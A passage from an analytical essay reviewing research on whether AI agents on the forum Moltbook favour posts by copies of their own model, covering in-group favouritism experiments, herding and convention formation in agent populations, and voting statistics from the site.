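After the script of equal sharing, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points on every model. It was negative on every model when the agent's own group had favoured outsiders. A fixed loyalty to the group would not reverse like this. GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in live games, where it divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, but it favoured its own group once it had seen groups do so. In the live games, its equal first moves had given it an equal norm to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

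An individual's past behavior could also outweigh group membership. In another script, the member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and the outsider had been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, but the four smallest still gave more to the member of their own group.

Copying within a conversation can't explain the results of Soffer and colleagues, whose models had no record of their group's behaviour. They suggest that models learned to favour their own group from training text, which is full of people trusting insiders and doubting strangers. Both explanations may be right. Older models may respond to a label alone because of their training, while some newer ones need to see a group favour itself first.

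An agent gives up nothing when it upvotes a post, so the better guide to voting is the version of the task in which it also gives up nothing. Most of the OpenAI models showed a strong label effect in that version, but GPT-6 Astra and the two newest Claude models showed none. A model that always divides points equally could still favour its own group when it votes, because five points each is an obvious fair way to divide ten, and there is no equally obvious answer to whether a post deserves an upvote.

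On Chen's account, agents would also have to see members of a group supporting one another before they copied that behavior. Populations of models do settle on shared conventions in experiments where they can observe each other's choices. An agent can't tell from Moltbook's vote totals whether Claude agents have been upvoting one another. It could notice a pattern of support in the comments if it knew which agents ran on Claude.

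### What agents on Moltbook can see

Moltbook doesn't seem to collect the name of the model an agent runs on. The registration example in skills.cat's *moltbook bot*, a copy of the site's instructions for agents, has fields for a name and a description but not for a model. The owner's configuration files stay on the machine that runs the agent, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* notes that they aren't accessible from Moltbook. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) describes the agents' instructions as hidden from outside observers.

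Few agents name their model in their profile, and even when one does, a reader may not see it before voting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) needed a separate lookup of each username to get profile details such as follower counts. According to another copy of the instructions, on skills.sh, the site shows an agent information about a post's author when the agent upvotes or comments. That is too late to affect the upvote, though it could affect whom the agent follows and how it votes next time.

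Usernames and descriptions sometimes hint at an agent's model. Among the prominent agents that Li and colleagues list, eudaemon_0 offers to connect other agents through "ClaudeConnect", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it runs on Claude. Starclawd-1 could be a pun on Claude or on the claws in OpenClaw. Names such as FinallyOffline and KingMolt don't indicate a model. An agent can also state its model in a post. A reader might guess the model from a post's style, but the preference would then depend on recognising the text.

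The reader would also have to identify its own model correctly, which isn't guaranteed, given GPT-4o's and Gemini's confusion about their own names.

By a rough calculation, profile labels could add few votes at present. Suppose the label "Claude" raised a Claude agent's chance of upvoting a post by ten percentage points, about three times the rise in conformity in the model-family test. If 1.5% of posts came from authors who named their model, the same share as among profiles, and every reader noticed the label, a hundred copies would add at most 0.15 votes to the average post, compared with the five that self-preference added in the earlier example. A post that named its author's model in the first line could gain ten votes from the same hundred copies.

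Every account on Moltbook is labelled as an AI agent. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models followed a wrong majority of AI assistants 17.4% of the time and a wrong majority of humans 11.8% of the time. A similar effect on Moltbook would make agents more inclined to agree with everything they read there, including text that people wrote and had their agents post, but it would not favour copies of the same model over agents on other models. Personas and declared memberships, such as Crustafarianism, are also much easier to see than which model an agent runs on. If labels sway votes on the site, they probably divide agents by persona and membership, with copies of the same model on both sides.

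## From a small preference to a large lead in votes

If copies of a model are slightly more likely to upvote one another's posts, the average post gains only a like or two, whichever of the four accounts explains the preference. But readers mostly see the top of a feed, where two likes can matter a great deal.

### An illustration with a hundred agents

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that seventy agents in a community run on model A and thirty on model B. Each agent writes one post, and all the posts are equally good. Each agent then reads the other ninety-nine posts without seeing anyone's votes. It likes a post with probability 0.25 if its own model wrote it and 0.20 if the other model did. The average totals are

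post by A: (69 × 0.25) + (30 × 0.20) = 23.25 likes

post by B: (29 × 0.25) + (70 × 0.20) = 21.25 likes

Both models favour their own posts equally. A's posts do better only because there are more A agents to vote for them.

A's posts average two more likes than B's, a lead of about 9%. The totals vary by more than that by chance, with a standard deviation of about four likes, so a post usually needs about thirty likes to reach the top five. That is almost seven more than the average for A's posts and almost nine more than the average for B's. About 7% of A's posts reach it, but only about 2.5% of B's. A's posts therefore fill about 87% of the top five places on average, although A wrote 70% of the posts.

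The result depends heavily on the size of the preference. If agents like their own model's posts with probability 0.205 instead of 0.25, A's average lead shrinks to 0.2 likes and its share of the top five to about 72%, which would be very hard to notice. In the experiments with a matched control, the remaining preference ranged from below zero to more than twenty points. The judges in those experiments chose between two answers rather than giving likes, so we can't tell from these figures which probability is more realistic.

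Assuming equal quality also overstates the preference's effect in practice. If quality varies enough to give the posts' expected totals a standard deviation of eight likes, many of the top posts are there because they are good, and A's share of the top five falls to about 79%.

If all hundred agents ran on model A, each post would get 19.8 likes on average without any preference, and 24.75, a quarter more, with a preference for posts by copies. Every post benefits equally, so the ranking doesn't change. The community would look more enthusiastic, but no view would gain an advantage over any other.

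A preference for typical text works differently. Suppose half of the posts are in the model's usual voice, and agents like these with probability 0.25 and the unusual half with probability 0.20. The typical posts take about 94% of the top five places instead of half. The four accounts therefore lead to different predictions for a feed.

| Account | All agents run on one model | Most agents run on one of several models |
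|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Posts in the model's default voice gain on posts in a strong persona. If the model recognises all posts equally well, totals rise and the ranking stays the same. | Posts that the larger model takes for its own gain, including good imitations. |
| Familiar text | The most predictable posts rise, whoever wrote them. | Posts in the larger model's usual style rise, including some by related models and by people. |
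| Judging error | Authorship has no effect. Posts with mistakes that the model can't see get votes from all the copies. | Posts that share the larger model's mistakes gain, whichever model wrote them. |
| Group labels | A label that everyone shares raises all totals and leaves the ranking alone. Labels for personas can change it. | Posts that carry the larger group's label gain, even if the label is false. Hidden labels have no effect. |

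In a mixed community, any of the four explanations could account for the larger model's posts reaching the top, so A's lead in the example wouldn't show which one is right. A community with only one model is a better test. If its most typical posts rise, a general preference for copies can't be the reason.

### Visible votes among people

The agents in the example voted without seeing the totals. When readers can see how popular something is, early votes can attract later ones. Two large experiments with people measured this effect.

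For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads, so the researchers could watch the same songs compete eight times.

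In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in another they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Visible download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

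The ranked column changed the songs' positions and made the counts more prominent, so the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, a 2021 paper on similar markets, reviews later attempts to separate them. One found that position had twice the impact of social influence, and another found that ranking did more than social influence to make outcomes unpredictable. A further experiment found no effect of social influence.

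In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) spent five months randomly changing the ratings of comments on a news site that, according to MIT News, works much like Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments. An artificial positive rating made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. People tended to correct artificial negative ratings. The positive effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

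More people voted on the comments whose ratings the researchers had changed, which accounts for part of the effect. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary for general readers, Taylor (2013) explains that the same groups of users also gave a larger share of upvotes than they otherwise would have. So the rating changed some people's opinions, or at least their votes.

Feedback like this magnifies luck as well as bias. In the worked example, once ten randomly chosen agents have read each post, A's posts have an average of 2.35 likes and B's have 2.15, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the feed fixed its top five at that point, A would hold a little over three quarters of the places, compared with 87% after everyone had voted independently. A feed that reacts quickly could therefore give the larger model fewer top places, but give the posts in those places a much bigger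 lead.

### Visible votes among agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the music experiment with 168,480 agents. They tested 13 models, using only one in each population, and gave each agent its own age, country and taste in music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend.

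For each model, agents in one world of 1,440 chose songs without any information about other agents. In eight worlds of 720 agents, songs appeared in random order, and agents saw the number of earlier recommendations beside each title. In eight more worlds, agents saw the same counts, but the most recommended songs appeared at the top.

The researchers measured how far each world's recommendations moved from the independent ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

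D = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is a song's share of the recommendations in that world, *q* is its share when agents chose alone, and the sum runs over all the songs. D is zero if the shares are identical. With counts alone, the average divergence was about nine times what the same formula gives for the people in the original experiment. With ranked lists it was about four times as large. Ranking increased the divergence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

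Early choices had a lasting influence. In the ranked worlds, for all 13 models, the first thirty agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. With counts alone, this held for 12 models, but among people it held only with ranked lists.

In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had. The agents' worlds showed no consistent change in either direction, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that a longer run might still have corrected the early lead.

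The comparison with people is loose, and less reliable than the comparison between models, because people listened to music while agents read lyrics. Models that reason before answering moved less from their independent choices, as did models that scored higher on a general test of ability. With ranked lists, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. The most capable models on a forum today may be influenced less by counts than most of the models in this study.

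Self-preference can't explain why different songs took the lead in different worlds. The agents had written none of the songs, which all came from the same music generator, and every world had the same songs. A population of copies can therefore produce a large, arbitrary lead without preferring its own writing.

The effect of position itself on an agent's choices is less clear. Without counts, most of the models picked songs almost evenly from the top to the bottom of the list. The instructions in the ranked worlds said that the most recommended songs came first, which may have drawn attention to popularity. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) found a strong effect of position in a simulated feed, where moving news up made agents engage with it more than four times as often as two other ways of promoting it did. A list of 48 short titles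 is probably easier to take in at once than a feed of full posts. An agent that fetches only the first page of a feed also can't vote for anything on later pages, even if position itself has little effect on its choices.

How strongly agents respond to vote counts also depends on the situation. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated 558 users of the Chinese site Weibo with one Qwen model. They varied how many posts each agent saw and what its instructions described as normal behaviour, such as mostly liking or mostly reposting posts. Agents' sensitivity to like counts varied with these conditions. An instruction to upvote everything one enjoys, like the one in Moltbook's shared file, may therefore change how much existing votes influence agents, as well as how many votes they cast.

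### A small forum in which agents vote

Choosing songs doesn't show whether votes change what agents write. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) used a setup closer to a forum. In each of 448 trials, twelve agents with different personas, all running on the same model, discussed a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content. The agents began with a balanced range of opinions. In each of six rounds, every agent wrote a short post, updated its opinion, and liked, ignored or downvoted up to five posts by others.

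In the control condition, agents saw only the topic. In the feed condition, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. The researchers then compared the words in the final posts, giving more weight to words that few posts shared. On their scale, where 1 means the same mixture of words, the feed raised average similarity by 0.0082 for four small models (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0121) and by 0.0109 for three somewhat larger ones (0.0069 to 0.0151).

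The rise is reliable but small, and agents can use the same words without holding the same opinion. Two agents might both write about "transparency" while one supports a label and the other opposes it. The researchers therefore measured what share of the agents who began on one designated side were still on it at the end. The feed did not reliably wipe out minority views. Among the four small models, it lowered the share who stayed by 3.9 percentage points, but one model, Qwen 3.5 4B, accounted for most of the drop. Among the larger models, the share fell by 1.0 point, and the interval included zero.

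This experiment is the nearest laboratory equivalent to copies voting on one another's posts, but it can't show whether self-preference contributed anything. All twelve agents in a trial ran on the same model, so none of them chose between a copy's post and another model's. The experiment also had no condition in which agents saw the same posts in random order, so the extra similarity may come just from reading other agents' posts, whether or not likes determined which ones they read.

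Usman and Williamson also added hostile accounts that pushed one side of the question. In some trials one account made the argument, and in others four accounts made it in different words, but every ordinary agent saw exactly one hostile post per round. Four accounts were not reliably more persuasive than one. The difference was slightly positive for the small models and slightly negative for the larger ones, and both intervals included zero. If this holds more widely, extra copies would sway readers mainly by getting an argument seen more often. But no agent saw two of the four accounts in the same feed, so the study didn't test what happens when several accounts visibly agree.

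### Conventions without self-preference

Agents can also come to agree when there is no text to prefer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of one model play a naming game. In each game, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each picked one of ten letters. Their scores rose if the letters matched and fell if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

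All four models tested settled on a single letter, three of them within fifteen rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Agents saw only letters and didn't learn which model their partners ran on, so self-preference can't have produced the result.

The study also gives an example of prior agreement. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the population always settled on "A", because nearly every agent chose "A" before interacting with any other. With ten letters that did not include "A", individual Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had no detectable favourite in their first game, but their populations settled on some letters much more often than others.

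Ashery and colleagues traced this to the agents' memories in a simpler game with two letters. An agent whose first game succeeded almost always used the same letter again, and one whose first game failed almost always switched. By the third game, agents with mixed memories favoured one of the letters. That letter then appeared in more successful games, which strengthened the preference. So the convention a group reaches is poor evidence of what its members preferred at the start. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that later work by the same researchers found that interaction can even reverse a preference.

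That paper also raises the objection that the game rewards agents for choosing the same word, which a forum doesn't do. Agents gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch, and researchers have long known that such rewards produce conventions.

The objection doesn't apply to *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), in which the agents received no reward. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. It was not asked to agree with anybody and had no memory of earlier choices.

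For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option followed one curve:

P(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

Here *m* is the share of agents with the first option minus the share with the second, and β is the "majority force", the strength of the model's tendency to follow the larger side. Suppose 60% of agents have the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent has about a 60% chance of choosing that option, and the majority stays roughly the same size. If β is 3, the chance is 77%, and the majority grows.

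The majority force usually weakened as groups grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. These are old models, but the more capable ones in this study followed the majority more strongly, whereas in the music experiment the more capable models were less swayed by popularity. The tasks may explain the difference, because an agent choosing between two meaningless options has only the majority to guide it, while one with lyrics to read can form its own opinion.

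A post about the sacredness of memory probably falls somewhere between the two. An agent may have an opinion about it but can't check whether that opinion is right. Majorities can also sway agents that have the right answer. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models with up to four billion parameters followed a unanimous wrong majority of seven 27.8% of the time. The figure was still 25.2% when two of the seven gave the right answer, but it fell to 3.5% when four did and the wrong answer was outnumbered. Models with 27 billion parameters or more followed the unanimous wrong majority only 7.1% of the time, and less with every additional dissenter.

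In most of these experiments, an agent could meet or see every other agent, whereas on a forum some accounts reach many more readers than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) returned to the naming game to study this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated up to 100,000 agents on different networks, using the probabilities with which four models choose between two words, given their memories. Sparse networks slowed agreement by up to twelve times and occasionally changed which word won. With GPT-4o's probabilities and 100,000 agents, "she" always beat "he" when any agent could meet any other, but "he" always won when each agent had only four contacts.

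The researchers then added agents that always used the same word. On the most unequal network, these agents typically had to make up 16% of the population to overturn an established convention when they were placed at random. They had to make up only 3% when they were the best-connected agents, and 35% when they were the least connected.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reached a different conclusion about networks. In its simulations, agents updated their confidence in a claim, and the network's connectivity did not explain the group's final confidence. Populations based on four of eight models became confident in false claims. The tasks differ enough that both results could be right. If the naming game is the better guide to a forum, a few widely read accounts that keep repeating a view could do more to establish it than a much larger number of copies that few agents read.

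## Whether votes and reading change agents on Moltbook

In the experiments on vote counts, agents chose songs or liked posts because researchers had asked them to. On Moltbook, an agent can read a post and comment on it without voting. If its votes depend mainly on its instructions or on which posts the feed shows it, a preference for copies of itself would have little effect on them. And if agents don't change what they write after reading one another's posts, votes can make a view look popular without leading more agents to express it.

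### How agents vote

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first forty days, and found that 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. About 46% of posts had at least one upvote. Posts averaged 2.4 upvotes, and the most popular had 7,858. Agents rarely downvoted. The comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, and posts received one downvote for every 163 upvotes. In the data that De Marzo and colleagues gathered up to October, downvotes were 0.31% of 13.5 million votes on posts. On Reddit they typically make up 10% to 20%.

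A score on Moltbook is therefore almost purely a count of approvals. A post that ten out of a thousand readers liked gets the same score as one that all ten of its readers liked. Even hostile content draws few downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automated classifier to identify the ten accounts that had posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material. Those accounts had 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with about 196 for the site as a whole.

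Agents seldom disagree in writing either. A second classifier labelled 34% of comments as supporting the text they replied to, 65% as having no argumentative connection with it, and 0.01% as disagreeing. The classifier was trained on human debates, so it may miss politer forms of disagreement. Still, people who look for dissent in the comments before concluding that a view is popular will rarely find any.

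Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes provide no information about quality. Upvotes correlate only weakly with a post's length (0.063) and with whether it contains a link (0.018). They correlate more strongly with its number of comments (0.317), which the researchers attribute to visibility. But length and links are poor measures of quality. A correlation on raw counts also depends heavily on a few posts when more than half the values are zero and another is 7,858.

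Many of the posts with no upvotes were spam. The largest submolt, m/general, held 63% of all posts, and 64% of those were automated messages that create units of a cryptocurrency, so these messages made up about 40% of all posts on the site. If most of them got no upvotes, most of the other posts got at least one. De Marzo and colleagues found that 86% of posts with a comment also had an upvote.

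They also found that upvotes grow more slowly than comments, roughly in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power of 0.79. A post with ten times as many comments has about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many. Neither downvotes nor the author's standing explained the difference, which held for posts of every age. Votes on posts are common and somewhat related to interest in the post, but agents that join a discussion don't necessarily upvote it. Votes on comments are too rare to support many conclusions.

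### The effect of the site's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and looked at what agents did before and after six changes. One was the new voting step, added around 1 March. The files had long advised agents to upvote good posts, but the researchers say agents ignored the advice until it became part of the checklist.

Their own figures support only a weaker claim. After the change, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Agents were evidently voting on posts before the instruction to vote appeared in the checklist. The data also cover only four days after the change, and the same rewrite included instructions to answer replies to their own posts first and not to post merely because time had passed. Posts per day fell by almost half. Any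 of this could explain the 0.4-point rise in the share of upvoted comments.

After the instructions began to forbid cryptocurrency promotion in m/general on 14 February, such posts fell only slightly faster than other posts there. They fell by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to 4,200, while all other posts in the submolt fell by about 79% amid the site's general decline. Cryptocurrency promotion's share of the submolt's posts therefore fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

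Changes to how often agents act had clearer effects. In early February the site told agents to check in every thirty minutes instead of every few hours. So many new posts appeared that the share of posts with any comments fell from 90% to 32%. Limits on new accounts cut their average number of first-day actions from 33 to four, although the site's server may have enforced those limits regardless of what the agents did.

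The shared files can therefore change how much agents do, but there is little evidence that they change which posts agents like. An edit reaches agents on every model at once, so a jump in votes afterwards is not evidence that copies have begun to favour one another.

### A few posts with most of the upvotes

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large group has everything. Price and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes in the first twelve days. Zerhoudi and colleagues found about 0.78 across posts over forty days, and at least 0.90 across agents. The top 1% of agents held 43.5% of all upvotes.

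Li, Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the top tenth of posts had 96.64% of the upvotes. That share implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87, so the coefficient of 0.78 must come from a different distribution. Votes were probably more concentrated in Moltbook's first days, though the studies may also differ in what they counted.

We would expect such inequality if agents mostly see posts that are already popular, as in the ranked song lists. Attention on Moltbook also fades quickly. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a ten-hour-old post attracts new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, so a post that goes unnoticed early has little chance of being noticed later. But a few very good posts among a lot of spam would also produce an unequal distribution.

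Some of the approval on Moltbook may not come from ordinary voting. An account's karma is its running total of approval. The account with the most karma had 235,000 from four posts, but four posts as popular as the most upvoted one in the data would have earned about 31,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the leading accounts got their karma from outside normal participation.

### Votes for typical posts

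The best evidence that votes depend on the text comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, who studied 42 submolts. They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then measured how close each post was to the average of the other posts in the same submolt that week. On their scale, 1 means the same direction of meaning and 0 means no relation. Across 348,212 posts by 5,818 agents, they estimated

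log(1 + score) = 0.28 × similarity + controls

The researchers controlled for the submolt and its size, the week, the length of the post and how long its author had been active. The 95% interval for the coefficient, 0.26 to 0.29, is probably too narrow because it treats the posts as independent, although each agent wrote about sixty. When the researchers shuffled the scores within each submolt, the relationship disappeared, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

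The effect is small. If similarity rises by 0.1, the score plus one rises by about 2.8%, so a post with nine upvotes would gain about 0.3 upvotes. Li, Han and colleagues call similarity the strongest correlate of a post's score, but they base this on comparing coefficients for variables on different scales. A one-unit rise in similarity would take a post from being unrelated to the submolt's average to matching it perfectly.

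A preference for familiar text would produce this result, because a submolt's usual kind of post should be easy for models to predict and so get upvoted a little more often. But the measure mainly captures what a post is about, while perplexity also depends on its wording. In a submolt about the digital currency USDC, a post about USDC will be close to the average, and agents may upvote it for being on topic. Quality could also matter, since a muddled post is likely to be both unusual and unpopular.

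Visibility is harder to rule out. The regression doesn't include the author's karma or number of followers, which Zerhoudi and colleagues found to be the best predictors of whether a post gets any response. Established accounts may write more typical posts and also have more readers. Popularity could also make a post look typical, because the average covers a whole week. If a post is popular on Monday and other agents imitate it by Friday, their posts will pull the week's average toward it.

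Self-preference would also fit this result. If most agents in a submolt run on one model, that model's habits will shape the average post, and posts by its copies will be closest to that average. The regression can't separate self-preference from a general liking for typical posts because it doesn't include which models the author and voters run on.

### Learning from votes and from other agents

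Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents adapt to one another. Their data contain 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, up to 8 February. For the first test they took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. They calculated

net progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts

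where distance is the difference in average meaning. Suppose an agent's posts about memory did well and its posts about the weather did badly. If it learned from this, its next ten posts would be closer to memory and further from the weather, and net progress would be positive. In fact the values centred on zero, and they looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores.

In the second test, Li, Li and Zhou compared the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the twenty it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones. The result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Agents also did not generally move towards the site's average, and the most active ones changed least.

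In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that approval makes agents post more, especially popular agents. They studied about a million posts from the site's first month, found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of all its posts came later. The share was about 60% for agents with the highest karma and fell to about 35% for agents with a karma of five.

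Among 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less like their profile descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

Neither result has a comparison group, and both could arise even if agents don't respond to votes. Suppose that an agent's most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts. The share of its posts that come after that one will then average (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), because the total includes the most upvoted post itself. This gives 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten, so the 35% among agents with little karma is about what chance would produce. The 60% among popular agents is higher than chance would produce, but the site's history could explain it. Posts got far more attention at the start of February than later, while the number of posts per day peaked around the 11th. An agent active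 throughout would therefore tend to have its most upvoted post early and many posts after it.

The evidence that agents shift away from their profiles has a similar weakness. Among agents active for at least a week, Feng and colleagues found that the average similarity to the profile fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh, whether or not a post had done well. A craze for creating cryptocurrency may have contributed. On 9 February, coded messages for creating it made up 96% of that day's posts, and an agent that joined in would have moved far from almost any profile. Even if votes did contribute to the shift, that would only show that agents moved away from their profiles, not that they moved towards what earns votes, which Li, Li and Zhou tested directly.

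Their null result also has limits. The average author in their data wrote seven or eight posts, but the first test needs about twenty and the second about forty, so both tests cover unusually busy accounts, some of which may be simple scripts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found one account that typically acted every 0.012 seconds. Many posts also have no votes, and when most of an agent's ten posts are tied on zero, the choice of the best three is arbitrary.

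Averages can also hide the adoption of an idea. Suppose an agent's posts normally have a similarity of 0.10 to a post calling memory sacred (these numbers are invented). After reading that post, the agent uses the idea in one of its next twenty posts, which has a similarity of 0.70. The other nineteen stay at 0.10, so the average rises only to 0.13. If thousands of agents did this, the idea would spread widely, but the test would hardly detect it.

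| Test | What it could detect | What it would miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Next ten posts against earlier high and low scorers (Li, Li and Zhou) | A steady move towards subjects that earn votes | An idea that an agent takes up only once or twice |
| Twenty posts before and after a comment (Li, Li and Zhou) | A broad shift towards a post the agent answered | Any effect of reading without commenting |
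| Share of posts after the most upvoted one (Feng and colleagues) | A large rise in posting after a success | Growth in activity across the whole site |
| Similarity to the profile before and after that post (Feng and colleagues) | A change of subject | The cause of the change, and whether the new subject came from other agents |

The contact test comes closest to measuring adoption. It suggests that commenting on a single post is unlikely to have a large, lasting effect on the agent that comments, at least among busy agents in the first two weeks. It does not rule out small or occasional effects, and nobody has tracked agents that read a post without commenting.

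### Sorting without adaptation

A community can become more uniform even if none of its members change. For example, a submolt might have ten agents, five that write about memory and five about trading. If the agents that write about trading leave and five more that write about memory arrive, the submolt will look as though it has reached agreement.

Li, Han and colleagues think this happens on Moltbook. Over 18 weeks, posts became more similar to one another in 23 of the 42 submolts they studied, and the change was significant in 12. Posts became significantly less similar in eight submolts, including the one devoted to memory. The site as a whole became more varied, and the submolts' vocabularies became less alike.

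The researchers then looked only at agents that had been active for at least ten weeks, which would have had the most time to adapt. None of the submolts that had grown more alike showed a significant trend in that direction among these agents. Newcomers, however, fitted in from the start. An agent's first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to its own submolt, compared with 0.34 to another submolt chosen at random. Agents whose posts were closer to the average also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

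However, an agent may have read a submolt's posts just before writing its first one, so some of the early fit could be imitation. Li, Han and colleagues point out that first posts resemble the submolt more than the agents' profile descriptions do, and they take this as evidence of sorting that goes beyond the profiles. Imitation on arrival would have the same effect. An agent with no lasting memory would have to imitate again at every visit and would show no gradual change over the weeks, so their results count against slow adaptation more than against imitation in general. Such imitation is too short-lived to count as adoption, but it still adds to apparent agreement.

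Accounts that post in several communities can make those communities appear to agree. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities of the same name. On Moltbook, 33.8% of agents posted in more than one of the five, compared with 0.5% of people on Reddit. This overlap explained most of the resemblance between the Moltbook communities. When the analysis included only agents that posted in a single community, the Moltbook communities were at least as distinct in topic as Reddit's. Someone who finds the same opinion in the philosophy and technology communities may therefore be reading the same few accounts.

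The same study found individual agents easier to tell apart than individual Reddit users. This is some evidence against the idea that copies all sound alike, though much of the difference came from very active accounts with unusual styles.

Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* and found that submolts differed less from one another than Reddit's communities did in 2008. This is compatible with the finding that submolts are becoming more different, since they could do so for months and still differ less than Reddit's communities did.

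Much of the repetition on the site is duplication. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34.1% of messages in the first three and a half days were exact duplicates, and that seven templates, several of them advertising cryptocurrencies, produced 16.1% of all messages. Once Holtz removed the duplicates, only 0.2% of sampled pairs shared more than half of their combined vocabulary, so agents seldom paraphrased one another closely. A phrase that appears two thousand times may come from a few accounts posting it repeatedly, so its frequency doesn't show how many agents adopted it.

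### A year on Chirper.ai

The strongest field evidence that agents influence one another comes from Chirper.ai, an older site that resembles X. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 agents made there between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents began with a "backstory", a prompt describing their personality, and each kept a record of its past posts and actions.

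The longer agents spent on the site, the less their posts resembled their backstories. The similarity between agents connected by a follow rose about sixfold over a year. It also rose among 4,805 agents without backstories, so matching backstories can't fully explain the increase.

Agents also sorted themselves here, and were 1.9 times as likely to follow a similar account. Measuring the change in similarity after the follow removes the initial resemblance, but not all of its later effects. For example, two agents interested in conspiracy theories could both move on to the same new theory without reading each other.

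Changes to the whole site could also explain the rise in similarity. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Chirper.ai ran its agents on a pool of model variants. If the operators replaced older variants during the year, many agents' writing could have changed together. Hashemi and Macy found that a detector became better at identifying posts as machine-written over time. They suggest that interaction reinforced the agents' style, but a change of models could have had the same effect. The rise in similarity is good evidence of influence only if unconnected agents didn't show a comparable rise over the same months. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

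They also trained a classifier to predict an agent's political leaning. With the backstory alone, it scored 64.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Adding the posts and opinions of connected agents raised this to 69.2, and raised the score for attitudes towards humans from 80.1 to 83.3. An agent's connections therefore provide some extra information about its views, which could be because agents influence their connections or because they choose like-minded ones.

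Chirper.ai's agents seem to have changed while Moltbook's did not, possibly because Li, Li and Zhou had less than two weeks of Moltbook data. Memory could also explain the difference, but researchers disagree about whether the agents on either platform have it. Hashemi and Macy describe Chirper.ai's agents as having memory, while Li, Li and Zhou list them as lacking it.

### The missing link to the models

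No study of Moltbook appears to link votes or replies to the model behind each account, so self-preference has not been measured on the platform. Di Ciocco and colleagues write that the agents' language models are "generally unknown to us". Goyal and colleagues also had no information about the models, the prompts, or which agents acted on their own.

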